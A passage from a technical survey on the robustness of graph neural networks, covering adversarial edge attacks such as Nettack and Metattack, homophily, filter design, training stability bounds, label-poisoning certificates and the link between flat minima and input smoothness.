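Suppose a graph has two classes of node, A with feature value +1 and B with −1, and every node has four neighbours. A two-layer linear GNN averages each node's value with its neighbours' values at each layer, and predicts class A if the final result is positive.

In this example, class-A nodes start at 1 and class-B nodes at -1, and each layer averages a node's value with those of its four neighbours. In a homophilous graph where three of the four neighbours share the node's class, a class-A node has the value $(1+3-1)/5=0.6$ after one layer and $0.6^2=0.36$ after two. In a mixed graph where only two share its class, the values are 0.2 and 0.04.

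An attacker now links a class-A target to a class-B node whose only other neighbour is also in class B. After one layer, the new neighbour has the value $(-1-1+1)/3=-0.33$. The target's own value after one layer falls to 0.33 in the homophilous graph and to 0 in the mixed one. The second layer then gives

$$\frac{0.33+3(0.6)-0.6-0.33}{6}=0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0+2(0.2)-2(0.2)-0.33}{6}=-0.06.$$

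The first target keeps its label and the second loses it, although both had the same degree and received the same new neighbour.

In this model, training can only multiply these results by a single weight. Giving class A a score of 1 requires a weight of $1/0.36\approx2.8$ on the homophilous graph and $1/0.04=25$ on the mixed one. The larger weight makes the embedding drift nine times as far for the same edit, but neither weight changes the sign of the result, so whether the label changes depends only on the neighbourhood at test time. Training matters more for models that can also learn how much weight to give each neighbour or each number of steps.

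### Attacks that add links between classes

Zhu and colleagues also used their simplified two-layer linear GNN to prove that effective edits reduce homophily, for any number of classes $C$. The proof assumes that each node's features indicate its class, apart from a uniform noise term. A share $h$ of each node's neighbours has the same class as the node, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The weights fit the training labels exactly and stay fixed during the attack. When $h$ is at least $1/C$, a single edit can lower the target node's margin only by removing a connection to a node of the same class or adding one to a node of another class. However, many edits that reduce homophily leave the predictions unchanged.

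Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to change one edge per target. All 424 effective attacks on Cora, PubMed and Citeseer reduced homophily, and all but one of them added an edge. Chance explains part of this result, since a random new edge in a graph with seven balanced classes joins different classes 86 per cent of the time. The result is stronger evidence for PubMed, where the corresponding figure is 67 per cent.

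The pattern was weaker on two other graphs. FB100, a Facebook network with two classes, has a homophily ratio of 0.53, and Snap, a patent network with five classes, has a ratio of 0.13. Only 50 per cent of effective attacks on FB100 and 65 per cent on Snap joined nodes with different true labels, which is no more than chance. But all of them joined the target to a node that the GCN had assigned to a different class. This is almost guaranteed, because Nettack chooses its edits using a simplified GCN. On these graphs, the attacks exploited differences between the model's predictions, which match differences between the true labels only where the model is accurate.

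A second theorem covers heterophilous graphs, where adding a link within a class can do harm. A well-connected node in such a graph has mostly neighbours from other classes, so its average can resemble another class more than its own. With five classes and a target with ten links, harm requires a very low $h$ and a new neighbour with at least seven links. For a neighbour with 20 links, $h$ must be below 0.084. Nettack's edits never met these conditions, because almost all the neighbours it added on FB100 and Snap had one or two links, and none had more than five.

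*GUARD* (2022) reports a similar preference in three other gradient-based attacks. Most of the nodes they chose as new neighbours on Cora and PubMed had at most two links. The GCN's normalisation gives such neighbours more weight, but low-degree nodes are also common in citation networks, so a fair test would compare their share among the chosen nodes with their share among all candidates.

The link between attacks and homophily may not extend to other tasks and architectures. In the film collaboration graphs studied in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), attacks on a GCN tended to break up communities, while attacks on a GIN tended to strengthen them by adding edges inside clusters and deleting edges between them.

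### Keeping a node's own features separate

Keeping a node's own vector separate, as GraphSAGE does, can protect the target in the mixed graph. Suppose each layer weights the node's own value and the average of its neighbours equally. The target's value is then 0.25 after two layers. The attacker's new link lowers it to 0.15, so the label does not change.

The table gives some of Zhu and colleagues' results for Cora. They retrained each model after Nettack had changed as many edges as the target node had. The last two columns show how many deleted or added edges the models could withstand on average, according to randomised smoothing certificates.

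| Model | Own vector separate | Accuracy on clean graph | Accuracy after Nettack | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 82.8% | 18.3% | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| GAT | No | 84.4% | 13.9% | 1.85 | 0.08 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 82.2% | 36.7% | 2.43 | 0.13 |
| H2GCN | Yes | 82.8% | 38.9% | 3.90 | 0.46 |
| GPR-GNN | Yes | 82.2% | 21.7% | 4.35 | 0.63 |
| APPNP | Yes | 72.2% | 58.3% | 8.52 | 1.86 |
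| Network without edges | – | 64.4% | 64.4% | – | – |

GraphSAGE and H2GCN were about twice as accurate as the GCN after the attack, with no clear loss on the clean graph. But separation alone is not enough, since GPR-GNN did little better than the GCN under Nettack despite its stronger certificates. APPNP, which mixes each node's initial prediction back in at every step, was far more robust but lost about ten points on the clean graph. Its results are closer to those of the network without edges, so some of its robustness probably comes from using the graph less. On Citeseer, the network without edges beat every GNN after the attack.

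The training graph can affect robustness because training influences how much a model relies on a node's neighbours. If nearly all linked nodes in the training graph share a label, training tends to give neighbours a large weight. This makes the model fragile at any test node whose neighbours have different labels.

### Filters fitted to one level of homophily

Even without an attacker, a model can fail on a new graph if its level of homophily differs from that of the training graph. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this in *EvenNet* for models that learn the coefficients $w_k$ of a filter $\sum_k w_kP^k$, where $P$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops.

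In a graph with two balanced classes and equal degrees, label the classes +1 and −1. Averaging over a node's neighbours multiplies its label by $2h-1$ on average. This factor is 0.6 for $h=0.8$ and −0.6 for $h=0.2$. Suppose training on the first graph produced the filter $P+P^2$:

$$h=0.8:\quad 0.6+0.36=0.96, \qquad\qquad h=0.2:\quad -0.6+0.36=-0.24.$$

On the second graph, the filter would assign most nodes to the wrong class. The filter $P^2$ gives 0.36 on both graphs because two sign changes cancel. Lei and colleagues therefore built EvenNet, which uses only even powers of $P$ and so leaves out neighbours at odd distances.

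Experiments to test the idea used artificial graphs with two classes, with separate graphs for training and testing. The test graph can stay the same type while the training graph changes, which isolates the effect of the learned weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for graphs with a strong preference for links either within or between classes.

| Model | Trained and tested on homophilous graphs | Trained on homophilous, tested on heterophilous | Trained and tested on heterophilous graphs | Trained on heterophilous, tested on homophilous |
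|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without edges | 57.9 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 |
| GCN | 75.2 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 77.9 |
| GPR-GNN | 95.9 | 53.5 | 96.0 | 66.5 |
| EvenNet | 95.3 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

GPR-GNN scored 96.0 per cent on heterophilous test graphs after training on a heterophilous graph, but only 53.5 per cent after training on a homophilous one, so the failure must come from the filter it learned. Lei and colleagues also tested a version that kept the odd powers but penalised their coefficients. On graphs with weaker homophily or heterophily, this version scored 78.1 per cent when trained on a homophilous graph and tested on heterophilous ones, compared with 56.2 for GPR-GNN and 82.6 for EvenNet.

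These tests especially suit EvenNet. In a two-class graph with no links inside a class, a walk of two steps always ends in the class where it began. With seven classes and each node's links spread evenly over the other six, this happens only one time in six, close to the one in seven expected by chance. The theorem in favour of even filters also assumes two classes, and it averages over all homophily ratios from 0 to 1 with equal weight. In real graphs, neighbours at odd distances carry useful information, and EvenNet scored below GPR-GNN on the clean versions of Cora (87.3 against 88.3 per cent) and Citeseer (78.7 against 80.2).

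### Edits around the labelled nodes

Poisoning can create such a difference in homophily within a single graph. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective* that poisoning attacks place nearly all their edits around the training nodes. The training loss of a two-layer GCN depends almost entirely on edges within two steps of a labelled node, so edits elsewhere can hardly change the weights.

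The version of Cora that Zhu and colleagues used had 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, and a tenth of the papers had training labels. An attacker allowed to make changes equal to 20 per cent of the links can make about 1,000. If each change adds a link to one labelled paper, the 250 or so labelled papers gain about four links each, which doubles their average degree. Spread at random, the changes would affect each paper only 0.8 times on average.

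*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) measured this concentration for Metattack. With an overall budget of 20 per cent, the attack changed more links between pairs of training nodes than the graph originally had. This does not take many edits, because few links join two training nodes. If a randomly chosen tenth of the nodes are labelled, only about one link in a hundred joins two of them, or about 50 links in Cora.

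Li and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to a shift between the training and test distributions. The model learns from labelled nodes whose neighbourhoods the attacker has altered, then must classify nodes whose neighbourhoods are mostly intact. Measurements by Lei and colleagues support this account. After Metattack on Cora, the homophily ratio was 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part. The difference was smaller for neighbours two steps away, at 0.52 and 0.65.

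The sign change that makes a filter fail on two-class graphs cannot fully explain this damage, because a ratio of 0.42 is still about three times the chance level for seven classes. Neighbours at even distances are not always safer either. After MinMax, another poisoning attack, the difference between the two parts of Cora was 0.38 for direct neighbours and 0.32 for neighbours two steps away.

EvenNet reached 77.7 per cent accuracy on Cora after Metattack, compared with 76.3 for GPR-GNN and 63.8 for a GCN. The even filter thus accounts for at most 1.5 points of EvenNet's 14-point advantage over the GCN. Zhu and colleagues used the attack's most destructive variant and reported much lower accuracies, 48.3 per cent for GPR-GNN and 32.0 for a GCN, with the same budget and share of training labels. Rankings from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the budgets match.

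The same problem occurs in anomaly detection, which aims to find unusual nodes such as fraudulent accounts. In *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) used an attack to give the training and test sets different levels of heterophily. They report that their method improved accuracy and robustness in this setting.

### Degree, density and receptive fields

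Like correlated features, degree affects stability at test time even when the weights are fixed. Density, the share of possible edges that exist, helps determine the size of a node's receptive field (the set of nodes that influence its prediction), and therefore how many predictions an edit can affect. In a graph without short loops where every node has $d$ links, deleting one edge affects $2d$ predictions of a two-layer GNN. With three layers the number is $2(1+(d-1)+(d-1)^2)$, which is 26 for $d=4$ and 1,742 for $d=30$. However, each prediction changes less in the denser graph if the layers average over neighbours.

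These properties are difficult to test one at a time. Colakoglu, for example, generated 5,000 graphs with eight classes, trained a separate GNN on each, and measured the relative change in output after random additions, deletions and rewirings of 1 to 20 per cent of the edges. Because the graphs had 256 to 1,024 nodes and an average degree of 20 to 40, a density of 0.04 could mean 20 links per node in a graph of 500 nodes or 40 in a graph of 1,000.

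Half the graphs came from a generator that produced adjusted homophily between 0.85 and 0.89. In the other half it ranged from 0.00 to 0.92, so only those graphs are much use for studying the effect of homophily. No two nodes in those graphs were more than eight steps apart, and Colakoglu's GNN combined values from up to nine steps away, so every prediction depended on the whole graph and the size of the receptive field hardly varied. Each graph was also used for both training and testing, which mixes the effect of the learned weights with that of the test neighbourhoods.

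To identify the important nodes and edges in a graph, Arike (2024), in *Beyond Spectral Graph Theory*, used explanation tools to find the small subgraph behind each prediction of a GCN or GAT, and counted how often each node or edge appeared in these subgraphs. The counts correlated with how much removing those nodes or edges affected the model's output. Degree may explain part of this correlation for nodes, since a well-connected node lies in many receptive fields and removing it also deletes many edges.

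Receptive fields also affect how much a model can learn from a few labels. In *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Donnat and colleagues (2026) address the apparent contradiction that GNNs can perform well with few labels yet are highly sensitive to changes in the graph. In their statistical model, a graph filter first mixes the node features, and one nonlinear function then turns each node's result into a predicted number. Each node's response is known with probability $\pi$, independently of the others.

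The expected squared error is at most the sum of three terms, which come from the limits of what the network can represent, the randomness of the data, and incomplete optimisation. This bound depends on $\pi$ and on the size of the receptive fields. If two nodes' receptive fields overlap, their predictions share some features, so the labelled nodes are not fully independent evidence. In Cora, the best-connected paper lies in the receptive fields of 168 others after a single layer. The proof of the bound handles this dependence by dividing the nodes into groups within which the predictions are independent.

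A GNN can learn from few labels because all nodes share the same filter coefficients and the same final function. This sharing may also partly explain why GNNs are sensitive to poisoning. The 140 papers usually labelled in Cora have about 560 links. An attacker who changes 100 of these links alters 18 per cent of the direct links from which the model learns, but less than 2 per cent of the links in the whole graph. The resulting error in the shared weights affects the predictions for every paper.

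Chen and colleagues' bound helps explain why a few labels can be enough, but it does not cover such an attack. It measures the error on new feature values while the graph stays the same, so it does not limit how far the predictions move when edges change.

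## How the learning algorithm carries the training data into the model

How far a changed training example moves a GNN's shared weights depends on the algorithm that fits them.

### Replacing one training example

Let $A_S$ be the model that an algorithm learns from a training set $S$ of $m$ examples, and let $S^i$ be the same set with example $i$ replaced. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta_m$ if

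$$\left|\mathbb E\,\ell(A_S,z)-\mathbb E\,\ell(A_{S^i},z)\right|\le 2\beta_m$$

for every training set, every replacement and every test example $z$. Here $\ell$ is the loss, and the average is over the random order in which the algorithm visits the examples. If $\beta_m$ shrinks like $1/m$, the gap between training error and test error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

In *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Verma and Zhang compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a one-layer GCN. Both runs start from the same weights and visit the examples in the same order. With probability $1/m$, a step uses the replaced example and pushes the two sets of weights apart. Otherwise both runs use the same example, but their gradients differ because their weights do, so the existing distance can grow. If $\lambda$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph filter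 and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then after $T$ steps

$$\beta_m\le\frac{c_1\,\eta\lambda^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1+c_2\,\eta\lambda^2\right)^{t-1}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on the loss and the activation function. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU. The paper's condition on the loss does not hold for the combination used in the paper's experiments, cross-entropy with the ELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. Replacing it with the usual smoothness condition gives a bound of the same form with different constants.

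The choice of filter greatly affects the bound for a star graph, in which 100 leaves link only to a central node. The largest eigenvalue of the star's adjacency matrix is $\sqrt{100}=10$, while that of the normalised adjacency matrix is 1. With $c_1=c_2=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, each step can double the distance between the weights if the filter is the adjacency matrix, but can increase it by only 1 per cent if the filter is the normalised matrix. After ten steps with 140 training examples, the bound is 7.3 for the adjacency matrix and 0.0007 for the normalised one.

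This comparison assumes that the values at a node and its neighbours together form a signal of length 1. In their experiments, Verma and Zhang scaled each node's features separately, which is a weaker restriction. If every leaf of the star has the value 1, the normalised filter gives the centre a value of $100\times0.1=10$, and the adjacency filter gives it 100.

The bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With the learning rate of 1 used in the experiments and both constants equal to 1, each step doubles the distance the bound allows, even for a filter with $\lambda=1$. A single pass through the data takes $m$ steps, so the bound grows with $m$ instead of shrinking. The claim that normalised filters are uniformly stable therefore requires the number of steps to stay almost fixed as the training set grows.

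In experiments, training was much more stable than the bound suggests. Verma and Zhang trained models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with and without a change to one training example, and tracked the distance between the two sets of weights over 100 passes. The distance soon settled at a fixed value when the filters were normalised. Unnormalised filters led to weights that were much further apart and a larger gap between training and test loss. The bound predicts which filters do better, but not that the distance stops growing.

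The analysis treats each labelled node and its neighbours as an independent example. Vasileiou and colleagues criticise several studies of node prediction for making this assumption, because examples from the same graph are correlated. Editing a single paper in Cora can therefore alter several training examples. The filter's role extends to other models. *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* bounds the gap between training and test error for models including GINs. These bounds scale with the largest singular value of the matrix that mixes the node features.

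Neither uniform stability nor stable outputs guarantees the other. For example, an algorithm could read the label of one training node and return a model that gives this label to every node of every graph. No change to the input can alter that model's output, but changing the one training label reverses all the predictions. In practice the two properties may improve together, because a normalised filter limits both the growth of weight differences during training and the growth of input errors afterwards.

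### Noisy labels, SGD and ridge regression

Uniform stability concerns the worst replacement of an example. Su and Wu (2025), in *On the Interplay between Graph Structure and Learning Algorithms*, study random errors in the labels instead. In their one-round model, a graph matrix mixes the node features once, which gives each node a vector $m$. The node's label is the number

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(m^\top\theta^*)+\varepsilon,$$

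where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The excess risk of a learned model is its expected squared error beyond that of the true weights. Su and Wu split it into a bias, which is the error of the average learned weights, and a variance, which measures how far the weights from one training sample lie from that average. The variance resembles training-set stability, since it includes the effect of label noise on the weights.

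SGD, with the weights averaged over the second half of training, can be compared with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[mm^\top]$, which measure how strongly the mixed features $m$ vary in each direction. If the ridge penalty is matched to the SGD step size $\gamma$, the variances of the two methods have nearly the same form. Their biases differ because, after $N$ samples, SGD's bias has an extra factor of $e^{-2N\gamma\mu_i}$ in the strong directions, so SGD learns the true weights much faster there.

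The drawback of SGD is that its upper bound requires a step size $\gamma$ of at most $1/\sum_i\mu_i$, where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues. If 200 eigenvalues are equal, $\gamma\mu_i$ is at most 1/200, so a step removes on average at most 0.5 per cent of the remaining error in any direction (ignoring the ReLU). If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i^2$, a step can remove 61 per cent of the error in the strongest direction. Ridge regression avoids this limit because it has no step size.

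The main theorem assumes the eigenvalues of the graph matrix fall as $1/i^\beta$ and that the features and the true weights align with them. When $\beta$ is large, SGD with a well-chosen step size is at least as good as ridge regression with any penalty, up to a constant factor. When $\beta$ is small, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty is at least as good as SGD. Su and Wu associate fast decay with power-law graphs, where a few nodes have very many links, and slow decay with regular graphs, where every node has the same number of links. In their experiments on artificial graphs with 200 features per node, SGD did better on the power-law graphs and ridge regression did better on the regular ones.

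The spectrum matters more than regularity. A graph that links every pair of $n$ nodes is regular, yet its adjacency matrix has one eigenvalue of $n-1$ and all its others are −1. Adding layers also makes the spectrum decay faster. If two eigenvalues of the graph matrix are 1 and 0.5, they become 1 and 0.125 after three linear layers. Su and Wu conclude that extra layers help if the true weights lie in the strong directions and hurt otherwise.

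This result assumes noisy labels but, like the bound of Chen and colleagues, it concerns expected error on an unchanged graph, not the effect of edge edits.

### Gradient descent can prefer an uninformative graph

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways. The learning algorithm's implicit bias, its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, then determines which model it learns. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) studies this bias for labels that depend only on the node features.

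Their simplest model is a one-layer linear GNN for graph classification. It has weights $w_1$ for a node's own features and $w_2$ for the sum over its neighbours, and it adds up the results over all nodes. The features of a node with $d_i$ links enter the neighbour sums $d_i$ times, so the output is

$$w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i d_i x_i.$$

Gradient descent leads the GNN to use the edges, although the GNN could ignore them by setting $w_2=0$. (A GCN cannot ignore them, because it uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours.) By a known theorem, gradient descent on separable data tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. On a regular graph where every node has $r$ links, the output is $(w_1+rw_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i$. Suppose there is one feature and the task requires $w_1+rw_2=1$. Without the edges, $w_1=1$ and the squared size of the weights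 is 1. With $r=10$, the weights $w_1=1/101$ and $w_2=10/101$ give the same output, but their squared size is $1/101$. In general, gradient descent ends with $w_2=rw_1$.

This preference makes the output sensitive to edges unrelated to the label. In the example, adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes the output by $w_2(x_i+x_j)$, which is about $0.1(x_i+x_j)$ for $r=10$ and $0.4(x_i+x_j)$ for $r=2$. The output of a model that had learned to ignore the graph would not change.

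A model trained on regular graphs still relies on edges, but this does no harm on other regular graphs. If every node of a test graph has $r'$ links, the output is $(1+rr')\,w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i$, which has the correct sign whatever $r'$ is. In a star of 20 nodes, however, a model trained on graphs with five links per node multiplies the centre's contribution by $1+5\times19=96$ and each leaf's by 6. The centre counts 16 times as much as a leaf, although the correct rule treats all nodes equally. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use large stars to prove that the test error can be at least 25 per cent even with unlimited training data.

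In the paper's test with 20-node graphs, a model trained on graphs in which every node had five links scored 100 per cent on other regular graphs, 100 per cent on random graphs in which each pair of nodes was linked with probability 0.2, and 75.9 per cent on stars. These scores follow the predicted order but seem too high. If the features are independent and follow a bell curve, as in the paper's other artificial data, the weights $w_2=5w_1$ should give about 87 per cent on these random graphs and 66 per cent on stars. The features in this test may have had a different distribution.

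Nonlinear GNNs showed the same tendency. On artificial graphs whose label depended only on the sum of the node features, a GNN with a ReLU reached 94.5 per cent accuracy with random edges and 97.5 per cent without edges. Of the graph types with edges, regular graphs gave the best accuracy, even though the weights on the neighbours were still larger than those on the nodes themselves.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then made real graphs more regular by adding edges between low-degree nodes, marking the new edges to distinguish them from the originals. Average accuracy, or the dataset's own metric, improved for all four architectures on all 11 datasets. For a GIN, it rose from 72.2 to 74.8 per cent on the protein dataset Proteins and from 58.9 to 59.7 per cent on ENZYMES. A network without edges still did better on ENZYMES, at 64.2 per cent. The added edges also shorten the paths between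 nodes, which may explain some of the gains. The experiment tested the models only on unaltered data, so it does not show whether they withstand edge edits better.

### Deliberate changes to the training data

An attacker can exploit the path from training data to weights directly. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), treats poisoning as two nested problems:

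$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*(\hat G)}(\hat G)\right),\qquad \theta^*(\hat G)=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta;\hat G).$$

The inner problem is training itself. Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting that normally stays fixed during training, and uses meta-learning to work out how changing this setting would affect the trained model. After one gradient step, for example, the weights are $\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\partial\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}/\partial\theta$. If $a$ is the weight of an edge, the effect of the edge on the new weights is

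$$\frac{d\theta_1}{da}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial a}.$$

Following this effect through all the training steps shows which edge changes would do the most damage after training.

According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), changing 5 per cent of the edges in Citeseer raised the share of misclassified nodes to over 30 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since the GCN in Zügner and Günnemann's work on certificates misclassified 33 per cent of unlabelled Citeseer papers without any attack. The results for Cora with a budget of 20 per cent are much clearer evidence of damage.

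An attacker can also change training labels without altering the graph. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, cite an attack in which changing one label lowered a GCN's accuracy by over 17 per cent on a small version of Cora-ML. On the Karate Club network, a small graph of friendships, they found that changing one particular label cut a GCN's accuracy by 50 per cent.

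### Certificates for poisoned training data

A certificate against poisoning has to cover every model that the attacker could cause the algorithm to learn. Retraining on each possible dataset is impractical, so Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, replace the network with a kernel that describes its training. For nodes $i$ and $j$, the neural tangent kernel is

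$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_\theta\left\langle\nabla_\theta f_i,\;\nabla_\theta f_j\right\rangle,$$

where $f_i$ is the network's output for node $i$ and the average is over random initial weights. A gradient step on node $j$ changes the output for node $i$ in proportion to this inner product. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so it determines the final predictions.

The method requires a specific training loss. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is correct by a margin of 1, plus a penalty on the weights of the last layer. An infinitely wide GNN trained this way gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a test node $t$ with the labelled nodes:

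$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

The labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1, and the sign of $p_t$ is the predicted class. Training only involves finding the numbers $\alpha_i$, which is a convex problem, so constraints that state its optimality conditions can replace the inner training problem. This gives a mixed-integer program, the same type of problem that exact verifiers solve for a fixed model.

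The effect of changed labels can be calculated by hand when the penalty is strong enough that every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$. Changing label $i$ then moves $p_t$ by $2CQ_{ti}$. Suppose five labelled nodes have the labels +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, and their kernel values with the test node are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $p_t=0.7C$, and changing the first label lowers it to $-0.3C$, which reverses the prediction. If the kernel values are instead 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, $p_t$ is still $0.7C$, but changing one label can lower it only to $0.1C$, so it takes two changes to reverse the prediction. Both predictions have the same margin, but the first is less stable because it relies more heavily on one labelled node.

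With a weaker penalty, the $\alpha_i$ also change when the labels do, so a solver must optimise over both together. The certificate of Sabanayagam and colleagues is exact for an infinitely wide network because the kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so $Q$ stays the same whichever labels the attacker changes. Gosch and colleagues study attacks on the features, which do affect the kernel. Their attacker can alter the features of some nodes by up to a set distance, while other nodes are known to be clean. The attacker may also alter the test node, which makes it a backdoor attack. They calculate limits for each kernel entry and allow the solver to use any values within them. Because this includes combinations that no real features could produce, their certificate is valid but can miss predictions that are safe.

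Real networks have finite width. If the narrowest layer has $w$ features, the difference from the kernel's prediction is at most of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Up to an unknown constant factor, this bound is 0.69 for 16 features and 0.09 for 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for a small GCN. GCNs also usually train with cross-entropy rather than the hinge loss. The solver's workload grows with the number of labelled nodes, because the label certificate needs a variable for every pair of them, which means 19,600 variables for 140 labelled nodes.

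Sabanayagam and colleagues also certify a whole test set at once, which matters because an attacker must use the same altered training set against every test node. Suppose the attacker can change only one label, and that reversing prediction A requires changing label 1 while reversing prediction B requires changing label 2. Neither prediction can be certified by itself, but any attack leaves at least one of them unchanged.

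Under this collective certificate, the ranking of architectures depended strongly on the dataset. On Karate Club, SGC was much more robust to one changed label than a GCN, although the two differ only in the GCN's ReLU. On every dataset, the robustness of most architectures plateaued at intermediate budgets, where letting the attacker change more labels did little further harm. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends certification to ensembles, which combine the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data.

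Both kernel certificates assume that the attacker does not change the graph's edges, so neither covers Metattack, which does. Changing an edge would alter many kernel entries at once, because it changes how the GNN mixes the features of all nearby nodes.

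## Flat minima, data geometry and smoothness in the input

Besides affecting algorithmic stability, the learning algorithm can affect output stability directly by favouring solutions whose output changes slowly with the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, proposed that large training steps lead to flat minima, where the training loss rises slowly as the weights change, and that networks at flat minima tend to have small gradients with respect to their inputs. Their theory covers ordinary networks, not GNNs.

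### Why large steps lead to flat minima

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, describes how sharply the loss curves. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in one direction. Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent on the full training set with step size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=15$, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. With $\lambda=25$, the factor is −1.5, and every step takes them further away. Training can settle only where every eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$, which is 20 in this example.

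Experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that full-batch training with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian exceeds $2/\eta$. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), this eigenvalue usually rises to $2/\eta$ during training and then stays close to it. Full-batch training therefore tends to end near the highest curvature at which it is stable, and this limit is lower for larger step sizes.

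Ma and Ying measure flatness by the trace $T$ of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, so a smaller $T$ means a flatter minimum. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error and the network fits all $n$ training examples exactly. If $a_i$ is the gradient of the output on example $i$ with respect to all the weights, then

$$T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|a_i\|^2.$$

The limit of $2/\eta$ on the largest eigenvalue constrains $T$ only weakly, because up to $n$ eigenvalues could be close to it. SGD is harder to keep stable, since each step uses a random batch of $B$ examples. Let $\hat H$ be the Hessian of one batch, and suppose the weights start at a random displacement from the minimum with variance 1 in every direction. One step changes the expected squared distance by

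$$-2\eta T+\eta^2\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat H^2),\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat H^2)\ge \frac{T^2}{B}.$$

Under Ma and Ying's condition for SGD to be stable, this change cannot be positive, so $T\le 2B/\eta$. This limit is simpler than those in their theorems, which limit the gradients one weight at a time. With $\eta=0.1$ and 5,000 training examples, it allows a trace of up to 400 for batches of 20 and up to 100,000 for full-batch training.

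### From flat minima to small input gradients

The second half of the argument relies on the first layer, where the network multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. The output $f$ depends on $x$ only through $z=W_1x$. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1}f=g\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^\top g.$$

The first gradient has Frobenius norm $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the second has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|g\|$. Eliminating $\|g\|$ gives

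$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|_F.$$

Squaring this, averaging over the training examples and replacing the first-layer gradient with the gradient for all the weights leads to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,T.$$

If the first-layer matrix has norm 2, the smallest input has length 4, and the trace is 8, then the mean squared input gradient is at most $\frac{4}{16}\cdot8=2$. SGD with a batch size of 1 and a step size of 0.25 could settle only at a minimum with a trace of 8 or less.

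Ma and Ying compared weight gradients and input gradients in trained image classifiers. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 FashionMNIST images from five classes, and a convolutional network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They varied either the step size or the batch size, with five runs per setting. The solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and both were smallest after training with large steps and small batches. They call the correlation strong, but report it in scatter plots without coefficients.

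The inequality does not fully explain this correlation, because $\|W_1\|$ can change too. In the FashionMNIST network it grew from 1.03 to 2.27 during training, which makes the bound almost five times as large for the same trace. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, trained 100 models for each combination of dataset and architecture. Input sensitivity correlated positively with the trace in all their experiments, but it sometimes correlated negatively with a bound of this type because of the factor in front of the trace. A measure that sums the sensitivities to the inputs of all layers consistently correlated positively with its own bound. The trace also correlated more strongly with input sensitivity than with the gap between training and test error.

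### Reaching beyond the training points

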